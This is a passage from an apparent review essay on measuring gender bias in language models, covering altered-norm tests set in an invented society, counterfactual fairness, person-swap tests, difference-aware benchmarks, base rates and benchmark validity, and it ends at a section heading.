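The facts improved every rank but only narrowed the gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical jobs from 7–9 places to 5–7. The programs were also poor at using the facts in general. When the question was about the occupation itself and not about Mary, the correct answer ranked between 7th and 10th on average. Weak reasoning therefore worsened all the results, and stereotypes worsened some of them further. An altered-norm test also has to separate weak reasoning from stereotyping.

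### A statement about everyone in a job

Zhang, Rayz and Pradhan (2023), in *Counteracts*, studied groups rather than individuals. They had seven models from 2018 and 2019 fill in the missing person in sentences about 58 jobs, such as "The … works as a nurse". Most of the 2,680 prompts began with another sentence, which could be a single counterexample ("The man worked as a nurse"), a general statement ("The nurse can be a male") or an irrelevant statement about a dog.

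The dog did not change which gender the models preferred. ALBERT's preference reversed after most kinds of counterexample, but not after the general statement. RoBERTa reacted most clearly to added sentences with the same structure as the one it had to complete. BERT and GPT-2 showed no consistent pattern. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models relied more on sentence structure and word position than on meaning.

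That conclusion is plausible for "The man worked as a nurse", since a model might just repeat "man". The general statement is a weaker test. A nurse can be male in our society too, even if nine in ten nurses are women, so a model that ignores the statement hasn't made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues hoped that counterexamples would move the models towards an even split, but the sentences don't imply one. The questions about Norland avoid this problem because their answers follow from the rules.

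The sentence "The person worked as a nurse" reversed the preferences of the BERT-type models even though it contains no information about gender, which matters for the design of any such test. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) describes a similar effect in how models choose pronouns for people in various roles. The models' choices correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each role is, but the correlation disappeared when the prompt also contained a short context about somebody else.

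A paragraph about Norland could therefore weaken a stereotype no matter what rules it contained. To check this, a researcher can add an equally long description of Norland's weather and railways and see how much the answers change. This control serves the same purpose as the paraphrase baseline in a person-swap test.

### If cats were vegetarians

A model also has to reason from a premise it has learned is false. Psychologists use sentences about imaginary situations to study how people do this, and *Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023) adapts their materials for language models. One item supposes that cats are vegetarians and continues with what families would feed them. The test compares the probabilities the model assigns to "cabbages" and "fish".

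They also wrote a version with a true premise, that cats are carnivores, and one that follows the supposition with "In reality" to return to the real world. "Fish" is correct in both. The table shows how often each model preferred the answer that fits the imaginary world, such as "cabbages", across 10,720 computer-generated items. A perfect model would score 0% with the true premise, 100% with the supposition alone and 0% after "In reality".

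| Model | True premise | Supposition | Supposition, then "In reality" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.5% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 14.3% | 34.2% | 39.4% |
| RoBERTa | 26.5% | 61.4% | 57.3% |
| MPNet | 15.6% | 66.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-3 | 2.5% | 71.3% | 28.0% |

All five models moved towards "cabbages" under the supposition, but four of them gave almost the same answers after "In reality". Those four were apparently reacting to the nearby word "vegetarians" rather than reasoning about an imaginary world. GPT-3 did much better, although on a small set of hand-written items its score fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%. These models are now of historical interest, but the control remains useful. After describing Norland, a researcher can move the wedding to a traditional village in our own world. A model that still has the guests stare at Danielle is probably reacting to "men" and "skirts" appearing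 close together.

Li and colleagues also found that models tended to favour the imaginary answer more strongly on items where their knowledge of the real answer was stronger. The strongest default expectations may therefore not be the hardest to override. The researchers suggest that common facts may also appear more often in hypothetical sentences, which would give a model more examples of those facts being reversed.

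Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, tested longer chains of reasoning. Their benchmark, CounterLogic, has 1,800 questions about whether a conclusion follows from its premises. They built it from sets of nested categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines, and put half of the sets in the wrong order, so that a premise might state that all cats are Siamese. Valid and invalid arguments each came with believable and unbelievable conclusions.

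Eleven models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, averaged 72% accuracy on CounterLogic and five other datasets when the content agreed with the models' prior knowledge and 58% when it conflicted, despite instructions to use only the premises. The gap was 27 points on one set of syllogisms and more than 30 points for two forms of argument that involve negation. For chains of "if … then" statements in CounterLogic, it was about 6 points for the shortest chains and not much larger for longer ones.

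These results are more useful for designing an altered-norm test than for predicting how a current model would do on one, because models have become much better at formal reasoning since then. The size of the gap for negation shows that wording matters, so "no man may propose" could be harder than "women propose" for reasons unrelated to gender. The comparison also includes valid arguments, on which a model that answered "no" to anything strange would do badly. A test about Norland therefore needs as many questions with the correct answer "yes" as with the correct answer "no".

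Joishy and colleagues also reduced the gap by first asking the model whether a statement was believable and then, in a separate turn, whether the conclusion followed. This halved the average gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. Putting both requests into one prompt didn't help. They explain the gap as a failure to suppress existing knowledge, which fits these results, but the first question may also just signal that the premises are hypothetical. An altered-norm test could easily add a similar step by first asking the model how Norland differs from its own society. If this helped, some of the errors probably came from confusion about which society's rules applied.

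### False norms about real countries

The largest of these studies that vary social norms uses real countries. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,261 scenarios for a benchmark called CultureLens, basing them on descriptions of social norms in 75 countries. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The documented norm is for the host to open it later. One version of the prompt names only the country, another adds this norm, and a third instead adds a contradictory norm that people open presents at once.

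Three open models either chose between two actions or gave advice in their own words, which two other models then compared with the documented norm. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the documented norm:

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice: country only | 75.6% | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Choice: country and true norm | 93.4% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
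| Choice: country and contradictory norm | 36.0% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
| Advice: country only | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice: country and true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Advice: country and contradictory norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

In the two-option task, the models followed the contradictory norm 56% to 71% of the time and the true one 93% to 98% of the time. This overstates the difference, because a true norm often recommends what the model would have chosen anyway. Dividing the net change in accuracy by the share of answers the norm could have changed corrects for this. Llama got 24.4% of answers wrong when given only the country. The true norm could correct those answers, and it raised accuracy by 17.8 points, or 73% of the possible gain. The contradictory norm could make the other 75.6% wrong, and it lowered accuracy by 39.6 points, or 52% of the possible loss. Across the three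 models, the figures were 73% to 88% for true norms and 50% to 65% for contradictory ones, so the models favoured true norms but still accepted many false ones.

Llama and Gemma retained their knowledge of the country when a prompt contradicted its documented norm. When Arif and colleagues blocked Llama from using the contradictory norm as it generated advice, the share of advice that agreed with the documented norm rose from 18.0% to 58.0%, almost the same as the 58.8% it reached when the prompt contained no norm. Gemma's share rose from 14.2% to 66.5%, against 68.0% with no norm. Both models also took in true and contradictory norms at the same stage of processing, which suggests that they did little to check a norm against their existing knowledge.

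A model that follows the contradictory norm in CultureLens gives bad advice about Indonesia, but a model that follows the stated norm in an altered-norm test is right, because Norland has no other norms to check it against. Arif and colleagues found that further training with contradictory norms raised the share of sound answers to between 85% and 93%. A model trained this way might do worse on an altered-norm test about a real country because it would reject the premise, a conflict that using a fictional country avoids.

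Naming a country in the prompt may help models follow a norm that goes against their usual answer. For true norms from countries outside the English-speaking world, models did so in 88% to 92% of cases when the prompt named the country, but in only 61% to 67% when it didn't. "In Norland, women propose" could therefore work better than "Suppose that women propose", although the study didn't include invented countries.

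Models scored lower on written advice when given the country alone, which is another reason to use stories as well as multiple-choice questions. Kazemi and colleagues also found a similar gap for gender, where their models could report a country's patterns but still write scripts that didn't match them. CultureLens covers social norms in general, so it doesn't show whether false norms about women and men are easier or harder for a model to accept.

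### Norms that nobody states

People in Norland wouldn't explain their rules to each other, so a newcomer would have to infer them from what others do. A test can require a model to infer the rules in the same way, which also prevents it from copying a rule out of the prompt.

In a small experiment, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, 2026) reversed 15 real norms by hand, for example changing respect for seniors to respect for children. A small model, Gemma 4 E4B, then held conversations with a character whose culture the prompt gave as "Unknown". A larger model played the character and afterwards scored the small model 1 for following the norm, 0 for partly following it and −1 for violating it. In one version, after each conversation the small model wrote down the norms it had inferred, and it could consult these notes in later conversations.

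The average score was −0.422 without notes and −0.033 with them. For ordinary norms from five countries, the same model scored 0.13 without notes and 0.34 with them. The notes helped in both cases, but even with them, the model violated the reversed norms at least as often as it fully followed them. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because they come from different scenarios and the character had a stated culture only in the ordinary ones. With 15 scenarios, the upward trend over repeated conversations could easily be due to chance.

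Under one rewritten norm, customers were supposed to be rude, wordy and dissatisfied. A chatbot trained to be polite might fail this test even if it understood the norm. Liu and colleagues' examples don't concern gender, but a reversed gender norm could raise the same problem if it required a model to portray women or men in a way that post-training discourages.

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) placed six models in simulated group chats whose other members followed a hidden norm. Some of the norms came in opposing pairs. The models complied 99.3% of the time when the group preferred informal forms of address, but only 64.3% when it preferred formal ones. The models mostly write informally anyway, so testing only informal groups would have made them seem better at picking up such norms than they are.

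For the same reason, the test needs a neighbouring society where men propose and wear trousers. The form of disapproval also seems to matter. In SCENE, models corrected their behaviour after 80.4% of direct complaints but only 61.4% of mocking remarks. A model may therefore learn less about Norland from a story in which the guests only smirk at Danielle's skirt than from one in which her aunt tells her to go home and change.

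### Separating gender from general difficulty

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly when a society has familiar norms. When the society reverses norms unrelated to gender, for example by expecting people to eat dessert before soup, the model answers 80% correctly. When the society reverses gendered norms, it answers 70% correctly. Then

general difficulty of reversed norms = 95 − 80 = 15 points

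difficulty specific to gender = 80 − 70 = 10 points

A study without the dessert questions would find a drop of 25 points and might blame gender for all of it.

This subtraction assumes that the model would answer familiar questions about gender and about meals equally well. It is safer to measure both:

gender-specific drop = (familiar gendered − reversed gendered) − (familiar other − reversed other)

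If the model scores 95% on both kinds of familiar question, the result is (95 − 70) − (95 − 80) = 10 points, as before. If it scores only 88% on familiar gendered questions, the result is (88 − 70) − (95 − 80) = 3 points. The other 7 of the original 10 points would then come from the gendered questions being harder whether or not the norms had changed.

The relative size of the two parts also depends on the scale. The model's log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.39 when norms unrelated to gender change, and to 0.85 when gendered norms change. The gender-specific part is 40% of the total drop in percentage points but about 26% in log-odds. Both scales are valid, but a researcher should choose one before seeing the results.

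The test also needs to be fairly large. With 200 questions in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the gender-specific drop is about 9 points, so a drop of 10 would be barely distinguishable from chance. With 1,000 per group, the margin is about 4 points. Both figures assume that the questions are independent, which they wouldn't be if they all came from a few rules. A thousand questions about proposals would mostly measure how the model handles proposals. To cover work, clothing, household roles and marriage, a benchmark would need many different rules in each area.

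The rules unrelated to gender should include some that the model has no expectations about. Wynn and colleagues wrote 48 arbitrary rules for their debates, partly because real societies have arbitrary but well-enforced customs such as dress codes and greetings. If a model follows arbitrary rules well but has trouble with a rule that dessert comes before soup, it can follow rules in general and struggles only when it has to override an expectation.

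Some societies in the test should reverse only part of the usual pattern. A model trained on fiction about societies ruled by women may treat Norland as one of them and swap the roles of women and men throughout. It would then answer every question about a fully reversed society correctly without applying any particular rule. In a society where women propose but also wear skirts, this shortcut would give the wrong answer about clothes.

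### Reading a failure

A model that has the guests stare at Daniel in Norland may have reasoned badly, avoided endorsing a gendered rule, or fallen back on its default expectation. These explanations predict different patterns of accuracy, as in this invented example:

| Cause of the errors | Familiar, not gendered | Reversed, not gendered | Familiar, gendered | Reversed, gendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
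| Weak reasoning only | 95% | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Weak reasoning and reluctance | 95% | 80% | 85% | 70% |
| Weak reasoning and a default expectation | 95% | 80% | 95% | 70% |

Reluctance and a default expectation both lead to a score of 70% on reversed gendered norms, so we can't tell them apart from that score alone. But a model that is reluctant to apply any gendered rule should also do worse when the rule is the familiar one, that men propose. The formula above gives a gender-specific drop of 0 for reluctance and 10 for a default expectation.

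However, reluctance may not be equally strong in both directions. If post-training has made a model object more to rules that confine women to the home than to rules that confine men there, its score on familiar household norms will fall further than its score on the reversed norms. The formula will then underestimate the effect of the model's default expectation.

Which wrong answer the model gives is further evidence of why it fails. Suppose Daniel and Danielle are both wearing skirts, and the model can answer that the guests stare at Daniel, at Danielle or at neither. A default expectation should lead to "Daniel", while reluctance should more often lead to "neither", perhaps with a remark that people can wear what they like. Weak reasoning should produce both kinds of error, including on the questions about dessert.

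Researchers can reduce a model's reluctance by making clear that the question is about what other people think. Kazemi and colleagues asked their models for a best estimate of what is most common and told them not to refuse or answer that it depends. A researcher could ask what guests in Norland would think of Daniel, and separately whether they would be right. If the model answers correctly only when it isn't asked to approve of the rule, it understood the rule. Asking the model to restate the rule after it has written the story also helps. If it restates the rule correctly but had everyone stare at Daniel, it failed for some reason other than missing the rule.

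### Reading a success

A model can get a perfect score and still have a default expectation. Without the description of the society, the same model might have guests stare at Daniel every time. CultureLens gives a reason to expect this, since the models it tested kept their knowledge of a country while following a norm that contradicted it. The test measures whether a model can set an expectation aside when told to, so a researcher has to run the questions without the description to identify the expectation.

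A model can also answer correctly without applying the norm. Zhang (2026), in *NormWorlds-CF*, built small worlds with invented rules in which a program can verify both the answer and the reasons for it. A model trained only on final answers reached perfect accuracy but scored zero when it had to show why a claim was false. This result may not apply to models trained differently.

Zhang also compares pairs of worlds that differ in one respect, and altered-norm tests can do the same. Changing the rule so that men propose instead of women should change the answer about Ingrid's friends, but changing only the rule about soup should not. A model that passes both checks over many rules is probably using the right rule for each answer, even if it can't explain why.

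The hardest possibility to rule out is deference, where the model follows whatever the prompt states about a society without considering whether to believe it. Deference usually gives the right answer for a fictional country, but that answer is little evidence of how the model would treat a false claim that women in a real country are not allowed to work as engineers. One way to detect deference is to vary who states the norm. The narrator could describe Norland as before, and then a tourist who spent one afternoon there could tell Daniel that only men propose. A model that has understood the story should still expect Ingrid to propose.

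## When treating women and men identically is the right standard

A person swap can establish that a model answers differently about Danielle than about Daniel. Calling that difference unfair takes a further argument, which usually runs like this:

1. The two inputs differ only in the person's gender.
2. The model's output differs too, by more than harmless rewording would explain.
3. Nothing justifies the difference.
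4. The model is therefore unfair.

Statistical tests on person swaps check whether the output really changed. Some philosophers and legal scholars deny that a person's gender can be changed while everything else about them stays the same, and different outputs for women and men are sometimes justified.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave the standard its best-known formal version. It requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for how gender and other factors produce the facts recorded about a person. Let A be gender, X the other recorded facts, and U the background factors that nothing in the model causes. Ŷ_a is the decision when the equations set gender to a. The decision is counterfactually fair if

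P(Ŷ_a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible decision y and every other gender a′. The left side describes the actual person. The right side describes the same person if her gender had been different and everything that gender causes had changed with it.

Suppose a firm ranks applicants by their years in a senior job, in a field where employers promote women two years later than equally able men. Senior years then equal U for a man and U − 2 for a woman. Danielle has four senior years, and the calculation has three steps:

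1. Infer her background factors from her record: 4 = U − 2, so U = 6.
2. Set her gender to male in the equations.
3. Recompute her record: as a man, she would have had six senior years.

The firm would have ranked her higher as a man, so the ranking isn't counterfactually fair, even though the firm never looks at anyone's gender. A person swap on her application wouldn't detect this, because it changes her name and pronouns but leaves her four years unchanged.

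The firm could fix the ranking by adding two years to every woman's total, so counterfactual fairness can require a decision-maker to consider gender. Kusner and colleagues give a similar example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, but members of one race also prefer them and are no more likely than others to have accidents. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone overcharges members of that race, and including race in the calculation can correct this.

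Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity, a much simpler definition that requires a firm to accept the same share of women as of men. If gender is independent of the background factors U, every counterfactually fair rule satisfies demographic parity, and Rosenblatt argues that any rule with demographic parity needs only a trivial change to become counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence. The independence assumption can fail in hiring. If only the most determined women apply to a male-dominated firm, the female applicants will have higher values of U than the male applicants. Equal shares also don't protect individuals, since a firm could favour men for one job and women for another and still accept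 the same share of each.

### Whether gender can change on its own

*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, by the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann, criticises counterfactual tests of racial discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make the corresponding argument about sex, using graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within departments, and it arose overall because women more often applied to departments with few places per applicant.

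In the usual causal analysis, sex influences choice of department, both influence admission, and holding the department fixed isolates the direct effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this treats sex and choice of department as separate when they aren't. They argue that in our society, part of what it means to be a woman is to be seen as less suited to mathematics. In their view, that expectation helps make up the social category and isn't an effect of some prior trait.

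They compare this to being Catholic. Sunday Mass is part of what Catholicism is, so neither causes the other. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, just as an individual woman can study mathematics. But if all Catholics attended a Saturday service at a temple instead, "Catholic" would mean something different.

They also ask why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps cruel. Rejecting women is worse in a particular way because society attaches roles and disadvantages to being a woman but not to having attached earlobes. A test that tries to isolate sex from those roles would therefore remove what makes the discrimination especially wrong.

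This objection applies to person swaps. "Daniel wore a skirt" and "Danielle wore a skirt" describe the same garment, but wearing it means something different for each of them. Leaving work early to collect a sick child also means something different for a father than for a mother.

One reply is that a test doesn't have to change anyone's gender. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names, and CVs with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Some researchers describe this as changing the employer's perception of race. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, prefers to describe it as changing a signal. The researcher gives the CV the name that the applicant would plausibly have had if their race had been different, without changing the applicant's race.

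Weinberger illustrates this with an imaginary society from Kohler-Hausmann's work, in which Royals wear purple capes and other people step off the pavement for them. Lending a cape to a commoner tests whether people on that pavement treat Royals differently, though it doesn't explain why Royals have their status.

The reply applies particularly well to language models, because a model has only the words about Danielle. But a name has to convey the intended group for the test to work. Bertrand and Mullainathan left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American but which people in a survey didn't perceive that way. A gender test that relied on "Robin" could fail for the same reason.

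Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that perceiving someone's race brings other beliefs with it. They cite studies in which names typical of Black Americans also triggered beliefs about income and criminal records. A researcher has to decide whether such beliefs are part of the effect of race or a distortion to remove, and they argue that this decision depends on a view about fair treatment. They want researchers to state and defend that view, but they don't reject tests of discrimination.

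For example, a model might rate Danielle lower than Daniel because it associates her name with parental leave. If a researcher states in both applications that the applicant plans no leave, the gap may disappear. People who think employers shouldn't guess about leave will conclude that the added statement hid the discrimination, while those who think the guess is legitimate will conclude that it made the comparison fair.

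Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, try to keep the causal approach while accepting that society constructs categories such as race and gender. Their analogy is a bird trained to peck at anything red. It pecks at a crimson object because the object is red, even though no one could remove the redness and leave the crimson. Similarly, gender can be a cause even though it consists of more specific features, and a researcher changes it by changing some of those features. The researcher has to list the features that make up gender, and others can then dispute the list.

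The choice of what to hold fixed when swapping gender can decide the result. Mossé and colleagues quote the US Supreme Court's instruction to courts, in a 2020 sex discrimination decision, to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Weinberger discusses the case of a man whose employer fires him for being married to a man. If he is compared with a woman married to a man, his sex made the difference, but if he is compared with a woman married to a woman, his sexual orientation did. Anyone who swaps Daniel's gender in a story about Daniel and his husband must likewise choose whether to change the husband to a wife.

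*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* argues more generally that applying counterfactual fairness requires choosing which counterfactual worlds to consider.

The objection refutes the claim that a swap isolates gender itself. It is much weaker against the narrower claim that a model responds to particular signals of gender, such as a name or a pronoun. The narrower claim is often enough to justify a complaint. If a bank's model offers Daniel a loan and refuses one to Danielle on otherwise identical applications, she has a complaint regardless of how gender is defined.

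### When a difference is warranted

A model should sometimes give different answers about women and men. Pregnancy is a possibility to consider for many women with abdominal pain and for very few men, so medical advice that changes when the patient's gender is swapped may be correct. Yang and colleagues left out such questions for this reason.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that research on fairness has neglected such cases. Of 37 earlier benchmarks they reviewed, 32 defined fairness as treating groups alike. Their examples include the US military draft, which applies to men but not to women, and a Claude model that wrongly answered that military fitness requirements were the same for both.

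They built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four sets are about facts, such as which group is overrepresented in an occupation or whom an employer may legally exclude. The other four depend on values, such as whether a profession should make a greater effort to recruit a certain group. Two scores summarise the results:

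difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for one

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where none was called for)

Suppose a model correctly picks out a group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for it, and picks one in 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000 = 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600/800 = 0.75. A model that always answers that the groups are the same would pass every swap test but score 0 for difference awareness.

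Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on earlier fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness. Sometimes a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation changed its answer to say that neither women nor men were.

The results on the factual questions are good evidence that a general instruction to be fair can make a model less accurate. The results on the value questions are harder to interpret, because someone who rejects affirmative action would mark some of the answers differently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to choose the sets whose values they accept. The scores also combine gender with race, religion and other categories, so they don't show how large the problem is for gender alone. The study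 did not cover medical reasons for treating groups differently.

Training for equal answers runs into the same difficulty, as Demir and colleagues found when they added prompts where gender or race should matter.

### Guessing from labour statistics

Whether a model should use base rates, such as the share of women in an occupation, is more controversial. Suppose a model has to choose a pronoun for each of 1,000 nurses, 900 of whom are women, and has no other information:

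| Rule | Errors about women | Errors about men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "she" | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Toss a coin | 450 | 50 | 500 |

Always guessing "she" for a nurse is far more accurate overall, but it is wrong about every male nurse. Someone who cares about total accuracy will prefer that guess, while others will object that each nurse deserves the same chance of a correct description and that the errors all fall on people who already don't fit the stereotype. The model can often avoid guessing. Wang and colleagues mention that a translation program can offer both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for the gender-neutral Turkish sentence "o bir doktor".

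Accuracy also doesn't settle whether a decision is fair. Kusner and colleagues describe a loan applicant who is likely to default because a prejudiced employer refused to hire her. Even if the bank predicted default perfectly, that employer's prejudice would still affect its decision. A defender of base rates can answer that the bank will still lose its money, and that correcting the injustice isn't the bank's job. Better predictions won't resolve this disagreement about who should bear the cost of discrimination.

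The strongest objection to base rates applies when they override evidence about the person. Bayes' rule shows how much weight they should keep:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if she is a doctor / probability if she is a nurse)

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on this kind of problem. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Before they were given any evidence, GPT-4o put the chance that the man was the doctor at a median of 73%, and Claude put it at 67%. The researchers then told the models that the woman, or in other runs the man, had performed surgery.

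If 30% of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery, the base rate still makes a small difference once we know who operated. GPT-4o started with a 73% chance that the man is the doctor, which rises to 99% if he operated. If the woman operated, the chance that she is the doctor rises from 27% to 92%. But in at least 99% of trials, the models estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. Given those estimates, whoever operated was certainly the doctor, and gender should no longer have mattered. The models' answers came close to this, although GPT-4o's tended to be somewhat too low.

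In a second experiment, the models first solved a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" considered the man more likely to be a doctor. They rated this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice. GPT-4o's median was 2 on every scale and Claude's was 1, while people in an earlier study gave medians of 3 to 4. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used gender base rates themselves.

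That conclusion is too strong. If a model's premise is that nurses never perform surgery, it follows that both people are doctors, so the man isn't more likely to be one. Person X let a base rate override decisive evidence, a mistake the models mostly avoided in their own answers. The models' description of the statement as inaccurate was justified, and there was some reason to call it unfair.

A pilot study provides better evidence of inconsistency. Person X made the same kind of claim about a man and a woman who had both carved a pig, put out a fire or poured concrete. People outside these trades sometimes do these things, so base rates remain relevant, yet both models condemned Person X. Human participants judged such claims less harshly for these jobs than for doctors. However, the models didn't give their own estimates for these cases. A fairer test would ask a model to estimate the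 chance that an unknown construction worker is a man, and later to judge a person who gave the same estimate.

### Equal for women and men, unequal for those who don't conform

A system can treat women and men equally as groups and still favour people who fit a gendered pattern. *Social Norm Bias* (Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2021) found this in programs that guess a person's occupation from an online biography. These programs predate current chatbots, but the problem isn't specific to older programs.

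The researchers used 397,340 biographies from 28 occupations and removed names, titles and pronouns before training. They also trained a second program to predict from the remaining words whether a biography had used "she" or "he", and used its estimate as a score for how feminine the biography was. The program's weights for individual words partly matched people's ratings of how masculine or feminine the words are, with a correlation of 0.68.

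For the women in each occupation, the researchers then measured whether the occupation program did better on more feminine or more masculine biographies. Finally, they correlated the results with the share of women in each occupation. A high correlation means the program does better on more masculine biographies in male-dominated jobs and on more feminine ones in female-dominated jobs.

They compared several ways of making the programs fairer. One sets different cut-offs for women and men so that the program recognises the same share of each. Another, adversarial training, penalises a program if a second program can work out a person's gender from its predictions. The group gap in this table is the typical difference between the shares of women and men whose occupation the program recognised:

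| Program and correction | Group gap | Correlation with norms | Same, without job-related words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, separate cut-offs | 0 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Word counts, adversarial | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Word embeddings, separate cut-offs | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Word embeddings, adversarial | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| BERT, separate cut-offs | 0 | 0.46 | −0.04 |

Separate cut-offs for women and men eliminated the gap between the groups but did not reduce the advantage for conforming women. Suppose a program gives one female surgeon a score of 0.55 and another, whose biography is more feminine, a score of 0.35. Lowering the cut-off for women from 0.5 to 0.4 may equalise the groups, but the first woman still ranks higher, and the program still fails to recognise the second as a surgeon.

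Some gendered words can be legitimate evidence of an occupation. "Computer" leans slightly masculine, for example, but a program should be able to use it to recognise a software engineer. The last column therefore shows the results when the researchers scored femininity using only words unrelated to the occupation. The correlation fell but remained substantial for the two simpler programs with separate cut-offs, and it disappeared for BERT, the most advanced of the three. The evidence that programs reward irrelevant signs of conformity is therefore good for the simpler ones and weak for BERT.

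The "norms" in *Social Norm Bias* are also patterns in how biographies of women and men differ, including facts such as attendance at a women's college. The study doesn't test whether anyone disapproves of women who depart from these patterns, but a recruiter who relied on such a program would still penalise them.

A person swap would miss this. Changing "she" to "he" has no effect on a program that never receives pronouns. Even if the program did receive them, the swap would not change the rest of the biography. If Danielle's biography mentions her family and describes her as warm, Daniel's does too after the swap, and both are disadvantaged equally. Women as a group are disadvantaged more because more of their biographies include such details.

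A better test would vary the biography's style separately from the person's gender, while keeping the qualifications the same. Counterfactual fairness covers the problem in principle, because the biography's style would have been different if the person's gender had been. Applying it requires a causal model of how gender affects what people write about themselves, and Cheng and colleagues note that such models are rarely available.

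### Reflecting, ignoring or challenging a society's norms

Some disagreements about bias come from tests that don't specify what the model is supposed to do. Wang and colleagues give the example of the prompt "The woman worked as", which doesn't indicate whether the completion should describe the world as it is or as it should be. More than half of the benchmarks they reviewed don't specify this either.

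In *Generalizing Fairness to Generative Language Models via Reformulation of Non-discrimination Criteria*, Sterlie, Weng and Feragen (2024) had GPT models write short anecdotes about people in various professions. One of their criteria, independence, requires that a character's gender be unrelated to the character's profession. They also compared the stories with US labour statistics and found that the models exaggerated the real differences. No model could both satisfy independence and match the statistics, because real occupations differ in their share of women.

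Reflecting a society's norms is most justified when a user wants to know about that society or wants a story set in it. But a model that repeats a norm may help to preserve it, even if most people privately dislike it.

Ignoring gender is easier to test and doesn't require a developer to take sides on each norm. Wang and colleagues note that recent US law has moved in this direction, but they object that ignoring group differences hides the effects of past discrimination, so people may attribute present inequalities to innate differences. Another limit is that removing names and pronouns didn't stop the biography programs from favouring conforming women.

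Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think antidiscrimination efforts are meant to change what categories such as sex mean, so that mathematics, for example, is no longer "a male-y thing". On that view, a model that shows an unrealistically high share of women among mathematicians could still be useful. The main difficulty is deciding who chooses which norms to challenge. A developer in one country could end up correcting the customs of users in another, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their questions probably rest on Western values.

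Identical treatment is easiest to defend when a model helps make a decision about a person and gender has no bearing on the decision's purpose, as with most loans and job applications. It is a poor standard for legal or medical questions where the facts differ for women and men, and for descriptions of a society that treats them differently.

Advice is harder to classify. Suppose Daniel asks a chatbot whether he should wear a skirt to his sister's wedding. If it gives him the same answer it would give Danielle, it may not mention that some guests are likely to stare, which he would probably want to know. It can tell him this without agreeing with the guests. Whether it should also encourage him to wear the skirt depends on how far a chatbot should try to influence its users' norms.

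## Whether test results predict behaviour in use

Suppose a developer decides that a hiring model should treat women and men identically, and the model passes a person-swap test. An employer will then use the model on longer documents, with different instructions and a cut-off for who gets an interview. The test result is useful only if it also holds under those conditions.

### What makes a test valid

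A test is valid if its scores are good evidence for the conclusions people draw from them. For a test of gender bias, this involves three questions:

- Does it measure what it names? Comparing "he" and "she" after "The plumber is" measures a default expectation. It isn't a test of hiring, whatever its title.
- Is the result stable? A model should score about the same on new questions of the same kind, or after harmless changes to the wording.
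- Does it predict what the model does in a real task? A model could prefer "he" for plumbers under every wording and still recommend female plumbers as often as male ones.

Test developers often leave these questions open. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

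### Standard tests and longer texts

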